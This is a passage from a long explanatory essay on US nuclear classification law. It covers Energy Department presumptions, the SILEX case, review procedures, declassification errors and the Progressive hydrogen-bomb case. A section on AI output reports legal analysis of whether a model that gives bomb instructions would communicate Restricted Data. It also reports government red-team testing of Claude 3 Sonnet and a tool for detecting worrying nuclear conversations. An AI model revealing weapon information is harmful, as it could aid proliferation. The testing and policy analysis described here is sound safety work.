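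| Civilian power reactors, except uranium enrichment technology | Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors neither share nor require | Whether civilian reactors use the same feature |

The pair on basic science and weapon designs is closest to the ordinary idea of separating principles from specifics. A physicist can explain why a chain reaction grows without describing a device that somebody might build, as a design specification does. The entry on designs also includes retired weapons, which fits Quist's argument that an obsolete bomb would still be useful to a terrorist. But the department's list of basic science includes engineering, so a general engineering result may be presumed unclassified at first even though it is technical information in Groves and Ridenour's sense.

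The material-properties pair is different, because a property of plutonium is a fact of nature at any pressure. Here the regulation separates facts by who can use them. Chemists, reactor engineers and people who handle waste need to know how uranium behaves under ordinary conditions. If only weapon designers have much use for its behaviour inside an explosion, keeping that secret does little harm to civilian science. The likelihood of independent discovery supports roughly the same division, since far more laboratories can work at standard temperature and pressure than can reproduce the conditions of an explosion.

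Because of the words "principally useful only", this boundary can move even when the facts don't change. Researchers in inertial confinement fusion, for example, try to produce energy by compressing small amounts of fuel to extreme pressures, often with lasers, so they have a civilian reason to study matter under some of the conditions that interest weapon designers. According to FAS, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released most of the previously classified research in that field during the 1990s. The two entries also don't cover properties measured at moderately high pressure, so reviewers have to judge those by the criteria.

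In the pair on production processes, the department applies the distinction between general and detailed information to industry. Anyone may explain that a centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning a gas, which tends to move the heavier atoms outwards. Details of a component that makes the machine work well enough to be useful are presumptively secret, and are close to Groves's class of solved problems. The word "critical" narrows the entry, so it excludes a detailed drawing of an unimportant pipe. But to apply the word, a reviewer has to know which steps gave engineers the most trouble, and outsiders generally do not.

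The role of civilian use is clearest in the pair of entries on reactors. The presumption of secrecy applies to features of a naval reactor, however sophisticated, only if civilian reactors neither share nor require them. If commercial designers adopt such a feature, it no longer fits the entry.

All these entries are presumptions, and anyone who wants a different result has to argue from them. The regulation defines "generally" to mean as a rule but not in every case, so a new item may differ in status from others in the same area. An earlier version required officials to justify exceptions separately and to publish an annual report. The department dropped both requirements in 2018, explaining that the director would have to justify any exception when applying the criteria anyway and that the public had requested the report only once since 1997. Outsiders can still read the presumptions,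 but they have less chance to see how often officials depart from them.

### SILEX and other private discoveries

Unlike the executive orders on classification, the Atomic Energy Act covers information that private people produce on their own. Officials have used this authority mostly by making requests. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. As Quist describes, the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates and 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and all four complied.

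Public-interest groups criticised the idea of privately generated Restricted Data. The department responded with a special procedure, according to Secrecy News (2001), an FAS newsletter. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify such information. They must do so in writing, cannot delegate the decision, and must announce it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

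The Secretary first used this procedure in June 2001, for a method of enriching uranium called SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). According to the notice in the Federal Register (2001), an Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing the process since 1992, and an American company, USEC, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. The Secretary classified information about "certain elements" of the process. The notice did not identify them, and the regulation did not require it to. An Energy Department official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the result.

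The decision to classify SILEX kept selected details of the process secret but left its name and general purpose public. FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* later drew attention to a Los Alamos paper that openly described the process in some new detail. Classification did not rule out commercial use, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina using the process. Arms-control advocates, including FAS, argued that the process raised distinctive proliferation concerns.

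SILEX is hard to reconcile with the idea that Restricted Data is secret from birth. Read literally, the Act made the sensitive elements secret as soon as engineers produced them, perhaps nine years before anyone marked them. Yet the notice announced a "decision to classify", as if the information had been unrestricted until the Secretary acted. For private discoveries, the regulation has made the procedure resemble ordinary classification much more closely, with a senior official deciding each case. The government still has the Act's power to classify information that it neither owns nor paid for.

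FAS first described SILEX as the only case of its kind, then published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's Office of Classification, recalled at least one other, involving a similar laser technology. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, remembered that in the early 1970s officials had also considered some work by KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified. Weston-Dawkes pointed to a 1972 public notice instructing anyone working on isotope separation to tell the Commission once they had demonstrated a process. The Commission needed the notice because automatic secrecy has little practical use if officials do not know the information exists.

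The correction also distinguishes new inventions from disputes over articles such as the one in *The Progressive*, which concerned information the government had already produced and classified. A private writer who independently arrives at an existing secret has not created a new one, so the Secretary may have nothing to decide.

### The legal status of AI output

Lawyers and officials have published little about whether an AI system's output could be Restricted Data. The most direct analysis is probably *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson. They think that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb "may well be communicating restricted data". They see a high chance of liability even if the model assembled the answer entirely from public sources.

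Their argument starts from the point that the Act applies to information regardless of its source. They compare models to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976. They write that the government classified his work. If a student's synthesis can be Restricted Data, they see no reason to treat a model's differently.

Zhang and Henderson also distinguish a model's outputs from the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if nuclear secrets can be recovered from the weights, the model or some of its weights might be born secret, and nobody could take them back after release. If a company keeps the weights private and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

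Liability also depends on a person's state of mind. The criminal provisions apply to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think that developers' own public warnings about nuclear risks could help show that they had reason to believe this. This part of the argument is weaker because it draws on the judge's approach in the *Progressive* case, which they acknowledge is not binding. A developer who warns of a danger and then works to prevent it also does not seem indifferent to the injury.

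If an AI model reproduces a weapon design the government has already classified, the output probably has the same status as the original. If it proposes an enrichment method that nobody has thought of, the SILEX procedure seems to apply, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to classify the method personally and in writing. The department wrote that procedure for rare cases, and it would be hard to use on a system that answers millions of questions.

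Officials also have reason to say little because, as the Energy Department warned in 2018, commenting on possible Restricted Data in the open literature could itself damage national security. Telling a developer publicly that a model's answer is classified would similarly suggest that the answer is correct. Testing has taken place in private. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the AI company Anthropic had been working since April of that year with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to test whether its model Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed that nobody had previously used such an advanced model in a top-secret environment. According to FedScoop, the partners later worked on a tool to detect worrying conversations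 about nuclear weapons. Neither project settles how the law treats dangerous information that a model still reveals.

*Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research. Such classification would apply to information about building AI systems, not to nuclear information the systems produce.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises the issue, along with guidance on how developers should test for it. They write that private conversations with officials might be enough for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will need a clear process. They also doubt that restricting information is the right policy if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene at later stages.

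## Energy Department classification reviews: guides, reviewers and errors

The Atomic Energy Act and the Energy Department's presumptions cover whole subjects, but officials have to decide whether to release individual documents. Suppose an engineer at a former uranium enrichment plant writes a report on why a pump corroded and wants to present it at a conference. Corrosion is part of materials science, which the department presumes to be unclassified. But the pump may belong to a critical production step, whose details the department presumes to be classified. Someone has to decide which parts of the report would reveal those details.

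### From the author to the final appeal

The engineer cannot skip review just because the report seems harmless. UCOR, a contractor that cleans up the department's Oak Ridge site, tells its staff in *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed* that the requirement applies even to unclassified information. A classified subject area is any area for which officials have written a classification guide. Under the Department of Energy's regulation, until the review, the engineer treats the draft as a working paper and protects it at the highest classification level it might contain. The draft must be reviewed when it leaves the group that produced it, goes into permanent files or has been kept for more than 180 days.

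A derivative classifier in the engineer's office can review the report if it is only for colleagues with clearances. Derivative classifiers apply decisions that others have made, retrain every two years, and may rule only on subjects they know from their own work. A conference paper needs a higher-level review. At headquarters, only the Office of Classification or its counterpart in the National Nuclear Security Administration can review a document for public release, according to the Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification Brochure for DOE HQ*.

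The reviewer compares the report with the relevant guide. If only a few passages describe the pump's role in the process, the engineer can move them to a classified addendum, which the regulation recommends when it is important to give the public as much information as possible. The engineer could then present the corrosion results and leave the addendum at the plant.

Derivative classifiers have more power to restrict information than to release it. They can classify a new report because it repeats a marked passage from an older one, but they cannot use an older document to lower a report's classification level. They also need separate authority to declassify anything.

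When no guide covers a report's subject, a derivative classifier cannot decide its classification. The report goes to the director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance applies and 90 days from receiving the report to decide a new question. Until the director decides, everyone must protect the report as at least Secret. The director adds the decision to a guide where appropriate, so that it can be applied to later cases.

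Under the regulation, people with access to Restricted Data are "encouraged and expected" to challenge classifications they think improper. Their agency must answer within 60 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, or does not come within 180 days, they can appeal to the director and then to the head of the larger office that oversees classification. Other agencies may only consider whether a reviewer applied the guide correctly, and a complaint that the guide itself is wrong must go to the director. Members of the public have 60 days to appeal a refused document request, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How does a person submit an appeal if DOE withholds classified information*.

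The Department of Energy's internal order *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) lets people who challenge the classification of ordinary national security information appeal further to an interagency panel. For Restricted Data, the department that writes the classification guides also decides the final appeal.

### What a guide contains

Quist reports that in 1995 the department had about 50 headquarters guides, with thousands of topics, and about 800 local guides. The specialists who write a guide turn broad rules into narrow statements. For example, they decide once which steps of a production process are "critical", so reviewers only have to match sentences to topics.

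Guides often separate the fact that something exists from the details of how it works. For example, the department presumes that the existence of certain weapon safety features is unclassified, while the weapons' vulnerabilities to sabotage are secret. Officials can then discuss weapon safety in public without explaining how to defeat those features.

Technical details can also be classified at different levels. *Classification Levels*, another of Quist's chapters, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Manhattan Project security manual from 1945. Under the manual, the complete design of key equipment for a critical stage was Secret, but the design of an incomplete component was only Confidential.

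Separating general principles from technical specifics works badly when a general fact is itself valuable, as when the Smyth Report showed which processes had worked. A departmental review group recognised this in 1997 and recommended closely guarding information that confirms the technical merits of different approaches to weapon development.

A classification guide may itself be classified because a list of secrets shows readers what is worth finding. In 1945 Tolman's committee recommended giving each reviewer only the relevant parts of the guide, since the whole would give an overall picture of the project, so the Army issued six versions. Today officials must restrict even unclassified guides to people who need them. The January 2001 edition of the department's list of what it has declassified, which runs to more than 150 pages, is public, but later editions are for official use only.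 An outside scientist therefore has a poor chance of working out the rules before writing.

### The dispute of 1946 and the move to whole fields

At first, the Army let nobody publish an item unless its guide specifically listed that item as unclassified. John Manley, one of the scientific reviewers, objected in July 1946. He wrote that a guide could be "a body of law" covering every possible point, in which case reviewers needed no scientific background, or it could help competent people apply their judgement consistently. Eleven days later, an Army engineer assured him that review would always require professional competence.

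Manley's objection matters most for research, because a guide's writers cannot list results that nobody has obtained yet. But when reviewers rely on judgement, the outcome depends on who reads the document. The present rule is a compromise somewhat closer to the Army's original position, because a derivative classifier who finds no applicable topic must refer the question upwards.

Reviewers using judgement approved most of the documents they saw. The Army declassified about 500 documents in 1946. In 1947, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed around 1,200 documents for the Atomic Energy Commission and recommended releasing more than 1,000. Authors may have submitted mainly documents they expected to pass. Even so, if reviewers approve more than four-fifths of the documents, most of their reviews only delay publication.

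In 1948 the Commission issued a guide to areas of research with a "low probability" of producing classified information. Laboratory directors could release reports in those areas themselves if they found no Restricted Data, but each laboratory first needed permission to treat a field as unclassified. In 1949 the Commission's laboratories published more than half of their technical papers this way, without formal declassification review.

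This saved a great deal of reading but risked missing an unexpected secret in a field considered harmless. The department estimated in the 1990s that officials had declassified all its basic science by 1953, all its civilian nuclear power information by 1959, and about half its weapon technology information by 1993.

### Quist's three questions

Guide writers still have to decide what to list as classified. Quist proposes that they first ask whether secrecy can work at all. His chapter *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, divides this into three questions.

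The government's power to control information may come from owning it, from a contract with whoever produced it, or from a statute, as with Restricted Data. It cannot control what people have already published or what a passer-by can see from the road. Other countries may hold the same information, but governments can agree to keep it secret, as the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany did informally for gas centrifuges in 1960.

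To judge whether adversaries already have a piece of information, a classifier needs an expert who follows unpublished work as well as journals, because researchers usually share results informally many months before they publish them. The classifier may also need intelligence reports, because a rival government will probably hide anything it considers militarily important. When the evidence is inadequate, Quist would presume that the adversary does not have the information, a presumption that favours secrecy most where foreign governments are most secretive. He borrows it from trade secret law, where a company need not prove that none of its competitors knows its secret.

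Quist thinks that classification may slow American work more than it delays anyone else if adversaries can readily get the information by calculating it, measuring it in a simple experiment, inferring it from published fragments or taking apart a product they can buy. He thinks the same applies to some discoveries that go beyond routine progress, since researchers in several countries often approach the same innovation at the same time. This is the independent-discovery test that Tolman and Smyth used in 1945, but without their limits on staff, equipment and time.

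### Weighing risks and benefits

Quist proposes, in nonbinding guidance, that officials compare the harm from release with the benefits if secrecy is feasible. He takes his standards from the department's practice and from the courts, where a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil judgment.

| Importance of the subject to national security | Circumstances | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
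| Crucial | All cases | Classify unless certain beyond a reasonable doubt that release would not help an adversary |
| Very important | No major civilian use | Release if the benefits outweigh the risks beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Very important | Major commercial or basic-science uses | Release if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks |
| Important | Ordinary cases | Classify if the risks outweigh the benefits, even slightly |
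| Important | Major significance for public debate | Classify only if the risks clearly outweigh the benefits |

Quist gives no weight to the benefits of releasing information on crucial subjects, but he starts from openness when a subject is merely important. He admits that officials can seldom measure the benefits or harms of release precisely, so the decision depends heavily on which category they choose. The government has also been wary of stating such a balancing test formally. A 1978 executive order included one for some declassification decisions, but the 1982 order that replaced it dropped the test because judges had begun to second-guess officials about harm to national security.

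Quist sees little reason to classify most breakthroughs in pure research. Turning one into military hardware usually takes five to ten years or more and hundreds of smaller technical steps. Even the atomic bomb took about six years from the discovery of fission, although scientists saw the military implications at once and the last three years were a huge, well-funded effort. He would classify basic research only rarely, when it is key information clearly related to national security. Basic and applied research are often hard to tell apart, so he does not think officials can simply release the basic research and classify the applied.

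Quist's argument about time fits the discovery of fission better than the graphite measurements of 1940. Those measurements were also basic physics, and weapons were years away, but scientists could tell from the results which kind of reactor to build. Quist partly allows for such cases, since he says classifying basic research might be justified if the research would show where a programme is heading or reveal a material that a secret programme depends on.

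### Fast reviews in the 1970s

In 1971, after newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Commission began a mass review to remove unnecessary secrecy. By the end of 1978, reviewers had examined about 2.8 million documents and declassified 52 per cent of them. Many reviewers were technical experts with little experience of classification, and they sometimes ruled on subjects outside their fields. The Commission also required only one review per document instead of the usual two.

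At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days. Each averaged about 470 documents a day, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day.

In May 1978 a visitor without a clearance found one of the declassified reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. It contained significant weapon design information. The department then selected about 2,000 declassified weapon reports by title, reviewed them again and reclassified about 100. Congress's General Accounting Office reported that 6 per cent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret, a figure based on a partial check of about 30 boxes. The department's own estimate for the whole programme was between 1 and 3 per cent, or roughly 15,000 to 44,000 documents.

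The figures show that trained people reading the same documents reached different conclusions in a noticeable share of cases. They are an imperfect measure of error, because the second reviewer may also be wrong or may be more cautious after a scandal. Quist adds that authors often include secrets their subject does not require. A report on reactors may mention a detail about weapons, which a reviewer who knows only reactors can miss. Some mistakes had nothing to do with judgement, such as the 14 reports that searchers found on the library's open shelves still carrying classified markings.

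### The reviews of 1995 and 1997

In 1994 the Energy Secretary asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the department's classification policies. According to Quist, its committee recommended in 1995 that the department keep strict security around "sharply defined and narrowly circumscribed areas" and reduce or end classification elsewhere. It also wanted those who argued for secrecy to have to prove that the damage from disclosure outweighed both its public benefit and the cost of trying to prevent it. Quist objects that this burden of proof conflicts with the Atomic Energy Act's presumption of secrecy.

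The department's Fundamental Classification Policy Review reported in 1997. About 50 people in seven working groups reviewed the department's classification guides. Each group held only four to six one-day meetings and mostly revised drafts written by the classification office. Quist remarks that a sceptic might think this made large changes less likely.

The group nevertheless recommended that Congress abolish the "born secret" doctrine and let the Secretary designate what is Restricted Data. It also wanted to move Formerly Restricted Data into the ordinary classification system and to give stricter protection to 137 topics identified in a classified annex.

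Two of its 21 principles concern the line between science and technology. Basic scientific information that does not reveal details of weapon design or material production should stay unclassified unless there is a compelling reason to believe it would significantly help someone gain or improve a nuclear capability. But open discussion of fundamental science "does not preclude classification of implementing technology". The group also conceded that classification could delay a country's first nuclear weapon but not prevent it.

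As a result, the department declassified many topics, some of which Quist thought needed more study first. The larger legal changes did not happen. The regulation in force in July 2026 still has a separate category of Formerly Restricted Data and presumes that new information within the definition is classified until the director decides.

### The search for nuclear secrets in released archives

A 1995 executive order required agencies to declassify historically valuable documents once they were 25 years old. To meet the deadline, some agencies released hundreds of thousands of pages after reading only a sample, and they missed nuclear information scattered among diplomatic and military files. In October 1998 Congress passed the Kyl-Lott amendment, which requires officials to read such records page by page unless the records are "highly unlikely" to contain Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted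 Data. The Energy Department also began searching records already open to the public.

By August 2006 the Energy Department had examined 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million, according to figures that William Burr of the National Security Archive obtained. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006) quotes his calculations. Reviewers had found 2,766 documents containing classified nuclear information, at an average cost of almost $8,000 per document, or about $3,300 per classified page. These totals work out to about 11 cents per page examined, although Burr gives 9 cents.

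Burr's cost per page implies that reviewers found about 6,700 classified pages, or roughly one in every 30,000. Sampling cannot reliably detect pages that rare unless the sample is very large. If the classified pages were spread evenly, a reviewer who read 1,000 pages at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would need to read about 90,000 to have a 95 per cent chance.

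When classified pages are this rare, false alarms are also a problem. Suppose reviewers caught every classified page but wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand. Over 204 million pages, they would flag about 204,000 harmless pages along with the 6,700 classified ones, so only about 3 per cent of their warnings would be right. For half the warnings to be right, they could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless page in 30,000. Counting the classified pages that reviewers find also doesn't show how many they miss.

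The pages were not in fact spread evenly, as results from separate searches show.

| Search | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search, 1999 | 948,000 | 14,890 | 1 in 64 | Quist |
| Fourth report, 2001 | About 28 million | 60 | 1 in 470,000 | Department of Energy |
| Twelfth report | About 1.28 million | 574 | 1 in 2,200 | Department of Energy |
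| Twenty-second report, 2006 | More than 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 | Federation of American Scientists |
| Twenty-fifth report | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 | Department of Energy |

The first search found more pages than Burr's totals allow for, so his figures probably exclude that search. It found pages at over 7,000 times the rate of the search in the fourth report. Reviewers who can identify in advance which collections contain more of these pages will therefore find far more of them for the same money than reviewers who read everything equally closely.

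Aftergood (2006) noted that the finds in the nineteenth report most often concerned where the military had once stored nuclear weapons, though reviewers also found some design information. In Ridenour's terms, the location of an old storage site is closer to an operational secret than to a fact of nature. Of the 115 classified pages found in that search, 16 contained Restricted Data and the rest contained Formerly Restricted Data. An earlier Department of Energy search of about 100 million pages found 80 pages of Restricted Data and 760 of Formerly Restricted Data.

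Burr thought it understandable to retrieve design information, but he wanted guidelines that focused on truly sensitive material. A search of more than 2.5 million pages strengthened his case, because reviewers found only nine that they considered classified, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) reports. To secure those nine pages, the department withdrew seven reels of microfilm that also held 2,100 harmless pages, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*.

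The search results don't show whether the programme was worth $22 million, because finding one page that seriously helped a bomb-maker could justify the cost, while finding thousands of pages about closed depots might not. Checking records before release is probably a better use of effort, since withdrawing a page does not erase copies that readers have already made. By late 1999, department audits had stopped other agencies from releasing about 22,500 pages containing nuclear information.

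### Over-classification and automation

Reviewers can also withhold information they should release, an error that is harder to count because outsiders cannot see what was withheld. In the clearest case, in 1947 and 1948, Commission officials withheld documents about wartime radiation experiments on people. Their reasons included concern about lawsuits, public opinion and "administrative embarrassment".

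Old documents can also stay secret because nobody has looked at them again. In 1958 the Commission sent teams to review papers held by 82 former contractors, and by June they had declassified about 4,500 of the first 5,500. The Commission had released much reactor technology in the meantime, so the original reviewers had not necessarily erred. Officials now review each guide every five years to try to limit this problem. But changing a guide does not remove the markings from existing documents, which someone still has to find and review.

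Software might reduce that labour. The U.S. Code requires the plan for preventing accidental releases to state how far agencies will use automated declassification technologies. There is little public evidence of how well such tools recognise nuclear information.

Ranking pages for human reviewers is easier for a program than clearing pages on its own, because even a crude program could direct reviewers to the collections with more secrets. A program that cleared pages without a human reader would need to miss very few secrets. That would be hard to test, since inspectors might have to read tens of thousands of cleared pages to find one mistake.

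The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), a December 2025 provision, requires the Energy Secretary to ensure that the department's documents containing national security information are checked for Restricted Data before anyone declassifies or releases them. The Secretary may not use automatic declassification, in which documents lose their protection on a set date, if it could release Restricted Data. When a reviewer classifies a document as Restricted Data, its front page must identify the reviewer and the guide or source document used for the decision.

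## United States v. The Progressive: a secret assembled from open sources

Most documents the Energy Department reviews come from the government or its contractors. But in February 1979 it received a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance. The department decided that parts of the article were Restricted Data, and the government went to court to stop publication. A judge had to decide whether a writer could produce a secret by combining information from open sources.

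### Morland's method

*The Progressive*, a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, had asked Morland to write about government secrecy. He had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) report in *Born Secret* that he spent six months reading, visiting weapons factories and museums, and interviewing people, including Energy Department officials. Wilson notes that Morland also used encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped work out the bomb's key design concept. Morland's article described in words and diagrams how a hydrogen bomb works but gave none of the measurements a builder would need.

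DeVolpi and his three co-authors were physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory that does not design weapons. They read a draft for the magazine and later helped its defence. Some of Morland's ideas were new to them, though none had ever tried to work out how to make a hydrogen bomb. They found serious technical errors, but thought the new ideas were plausible and that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably deduce them. They could not tell how closely the diagrams resembled real weapons, or what was missing.

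Morland had more help than a pure test of independent discovery would allow. During his research, two of the Argonne physicists commented on the plausibility of some of his findings, feedback of a kind that the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were not allowed. Neither Argonne physicist had access to secret information about hydrogen bombs at the time.

The draft also divided people who disliked secrecy. George Stanford, one of the Argonne four, warned the magazine that publication might remove some of the bomb's mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Sam Day, the managing editor, replied that removing the mystique was a main purpose of the article. He did not think the mystique deterred any government that wanted the bomb and had the industry to build it.

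Another reader passed his copy to an academic, who gave it to the Energy Department. The editors also sent the department a copy. According to the federal judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), their covering letter asked officials to verify the article's technical accuracy. Either a correction or an approval would have shown the editors which statements were true. Officials replied that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

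### What each side said was public

The government accepted that some of Morland's information was public but said the article also had a core that nobody had published. It also argued that even public information could be censored if someone drew it together in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Courts, it said, should therefore consider the practical effect of a disclosure as well as whether each fact had appeared before. The government saw most of the danger in Morland's explanation of concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together.

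Hans Bethe supported the government, although the Atomic Energy Commission had cut his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. He said in a sworn statement that the design concepts were not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. The magazine printed excerpts from both sides' statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979). One government witness wrote that getting from public information to Morland's description "would require extensive analysis and creativity". Another noted that the existing thermonuclear powers had taken two to nine years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

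Physicists for the defence replied that the basic principles followed from widely available information and ordinary physics. One said that working them out would take hours, not years. Another argued that people who work with classified information struggle to judge what outsiders can deduce from unclassified literature.

That last objection also applied to several of the defence's witnesses, who had read Morland's article or worked on weapons and so knew the answer before they estimated how hard it was to find. Five others could not legally read the article. The Justice Department had refused to clear three of them before the hearing, and the other two had refused clearances on principle. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested that the court appoint an independent panel of experts, but the judge thought this would only produce more conflicting opinions.

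### Why the judge granted the injunction

Judge Warren concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in public sources. He also thought the author's skill mattered even where the information was public, because Morland had needed to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions or guess correctly. Warren compared him to the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which thousands of people could see but very few could use to do the calculation.

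The comparison also supports the magazine's case. Taylor shows that a specialist who has seen nothing secret can reach an answer that is far from obvious to most readers. A government that wants hydrogen bombs would presumably employ such specialists.

Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized nation time by helping it avoid "blind alleys", though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large industry and resourceful scientists. As an example of a blind alley, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s left an elementary feature of the chain reaction out of an equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test. This is weaker evidence that the secret was hard to find because, as DeVolpi and colleagues point out,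 most small countries would gain nothing militarily from hydrogen bombs, since simpler atomic bombs are destructive enough.

Judge Warren's test was stricter than Tolman and Smyth's limit of fifteen scientists for a year. He asked whether publication could materially reduce the time certain countries would need, but he did not say how much time was material.

Warren also had to reconcile an injunction with the First Amendment. American courts strongly presume that prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for cases such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment,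 and no specific statute applied. He held that publishing technical information about the hydrogen bomb was analogous to publishing troop movements.

In Ridenour's terms, this treats a technical secret, which foreign physicists can work out for themselves, as an operational one. The harm would also come more slowly, because a country that read Morland's article would still have needed years of industrial work, whereas a submarine can sink a troopship within days.

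Warren ultimately relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but that error could later be corrected. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he might help bring about a nuclear war. Warren compared the worst outcome on each side without estimating how likely either was. The same reasoning would justify an injunction against almost any publication with a conceivable link to nuclear war. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the government had not shown that publication would surely cause direct and immediate damage.

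Judge Warren also distinguished between general and specific information. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the bomb's construction to debate nuclear policy. Morland answered that citizens needed those details to reach informed opinions, and the editor, Erwin Knoll, said publication would show that the secrecy system did not work. Before the lawsuit, the Argonne physicists had felt that Morland could make his case with much less specific comments about the bomb, a view that partly matched Warren's.

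Before granting the injunction, Warren offered to appoint five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, to discuss the disputed passages. The magazine's lawyer told him that the editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. Warren issued the injunction on 26 March and believed it was the first of its kind in American history.

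### The case collapses

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Newspapers and magazines had also printed articles on the subject since March.

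Warren refused, citing an earlier appeals court ruling that classified information enters the public domain only when the government officially discloses it. That court had reasoned that readers treat reports from uncertain sources with caution but would believe an official in a position to know. Warren dismissed the press articles as speculative and general. He also held that the two library reports did not count, because officials had released them by mistake and removed them once they noticed. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had already read them.

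The two parts of this reasoning are hard to reconcile. The library reports came from inside the weapons programme, so a foreign reader had good reason to trust them, and they were no less reliable because an official had released them by mistake. The ruling makes more sense as a legal rule about when the government gives up its right to secrecy than as an account of what other countries could have learned.

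By the time of the appeal in September, the government had begun to argue that the First Amendment did not protect technical information. If the appeals court had accepted this argument, the distinction between general ideas and technical specifics would have become a constitutional boundary. The *Chicago Tribune* objected that in a technological age, public questions often depend on highly technical disputes.

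Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had run a contest as a hobby for hydrogen bomb designs based on public information. He sent the entries to the Energy Department for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. Without having seen Morland's description, he worked out his own design from his reading and the entries, and described it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The department classified the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, published it on 16 September. The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive*, saying that the letter had revealed the secret.

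On 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in a one-word order, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). No higher court ruled on whether the Atomic Energy Act could make a private person's work secret from the moment it was created. *The Progressive* published the article in November. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later classification cases, though other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's preliminary ruling.

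### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

Before the lawsuit, Morland's article was an outsider's guess. The Argonne physicists, who knew far more physics than he did, could not say whether it matched real weapons. The government's witnesses then stated publicly that, despite some errors, it correctly described the basic principles. One wrote that earlier publications had mixed correct hints with incorrect ones. Warren found that public sources suggested several possible designs but that none correctly described the type used in American weapons. Anyone who later obtained the article would know that it deserved more trust than other public descriptions.

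The Argonne physicists complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, that the government had breached its own security by saying Morland was essentially right. They argued that nobody could have deduced this from public information. Glenn's committee sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, published it in defiance of a government order.

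Officials had created much of this problem by suing, but after that they had few good choices. They had to convince a judge that publication would do grave harm, which implied that the article described the bomb correctly, since a wrong description would have harmed nobody. They filed some of their evidence in secret, but secret evidence is harder for the other side to answer. Norris Bradbury had raised a smaller version of the problem over the Pennsylvania scientists' book.

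### Compilations with and without added value

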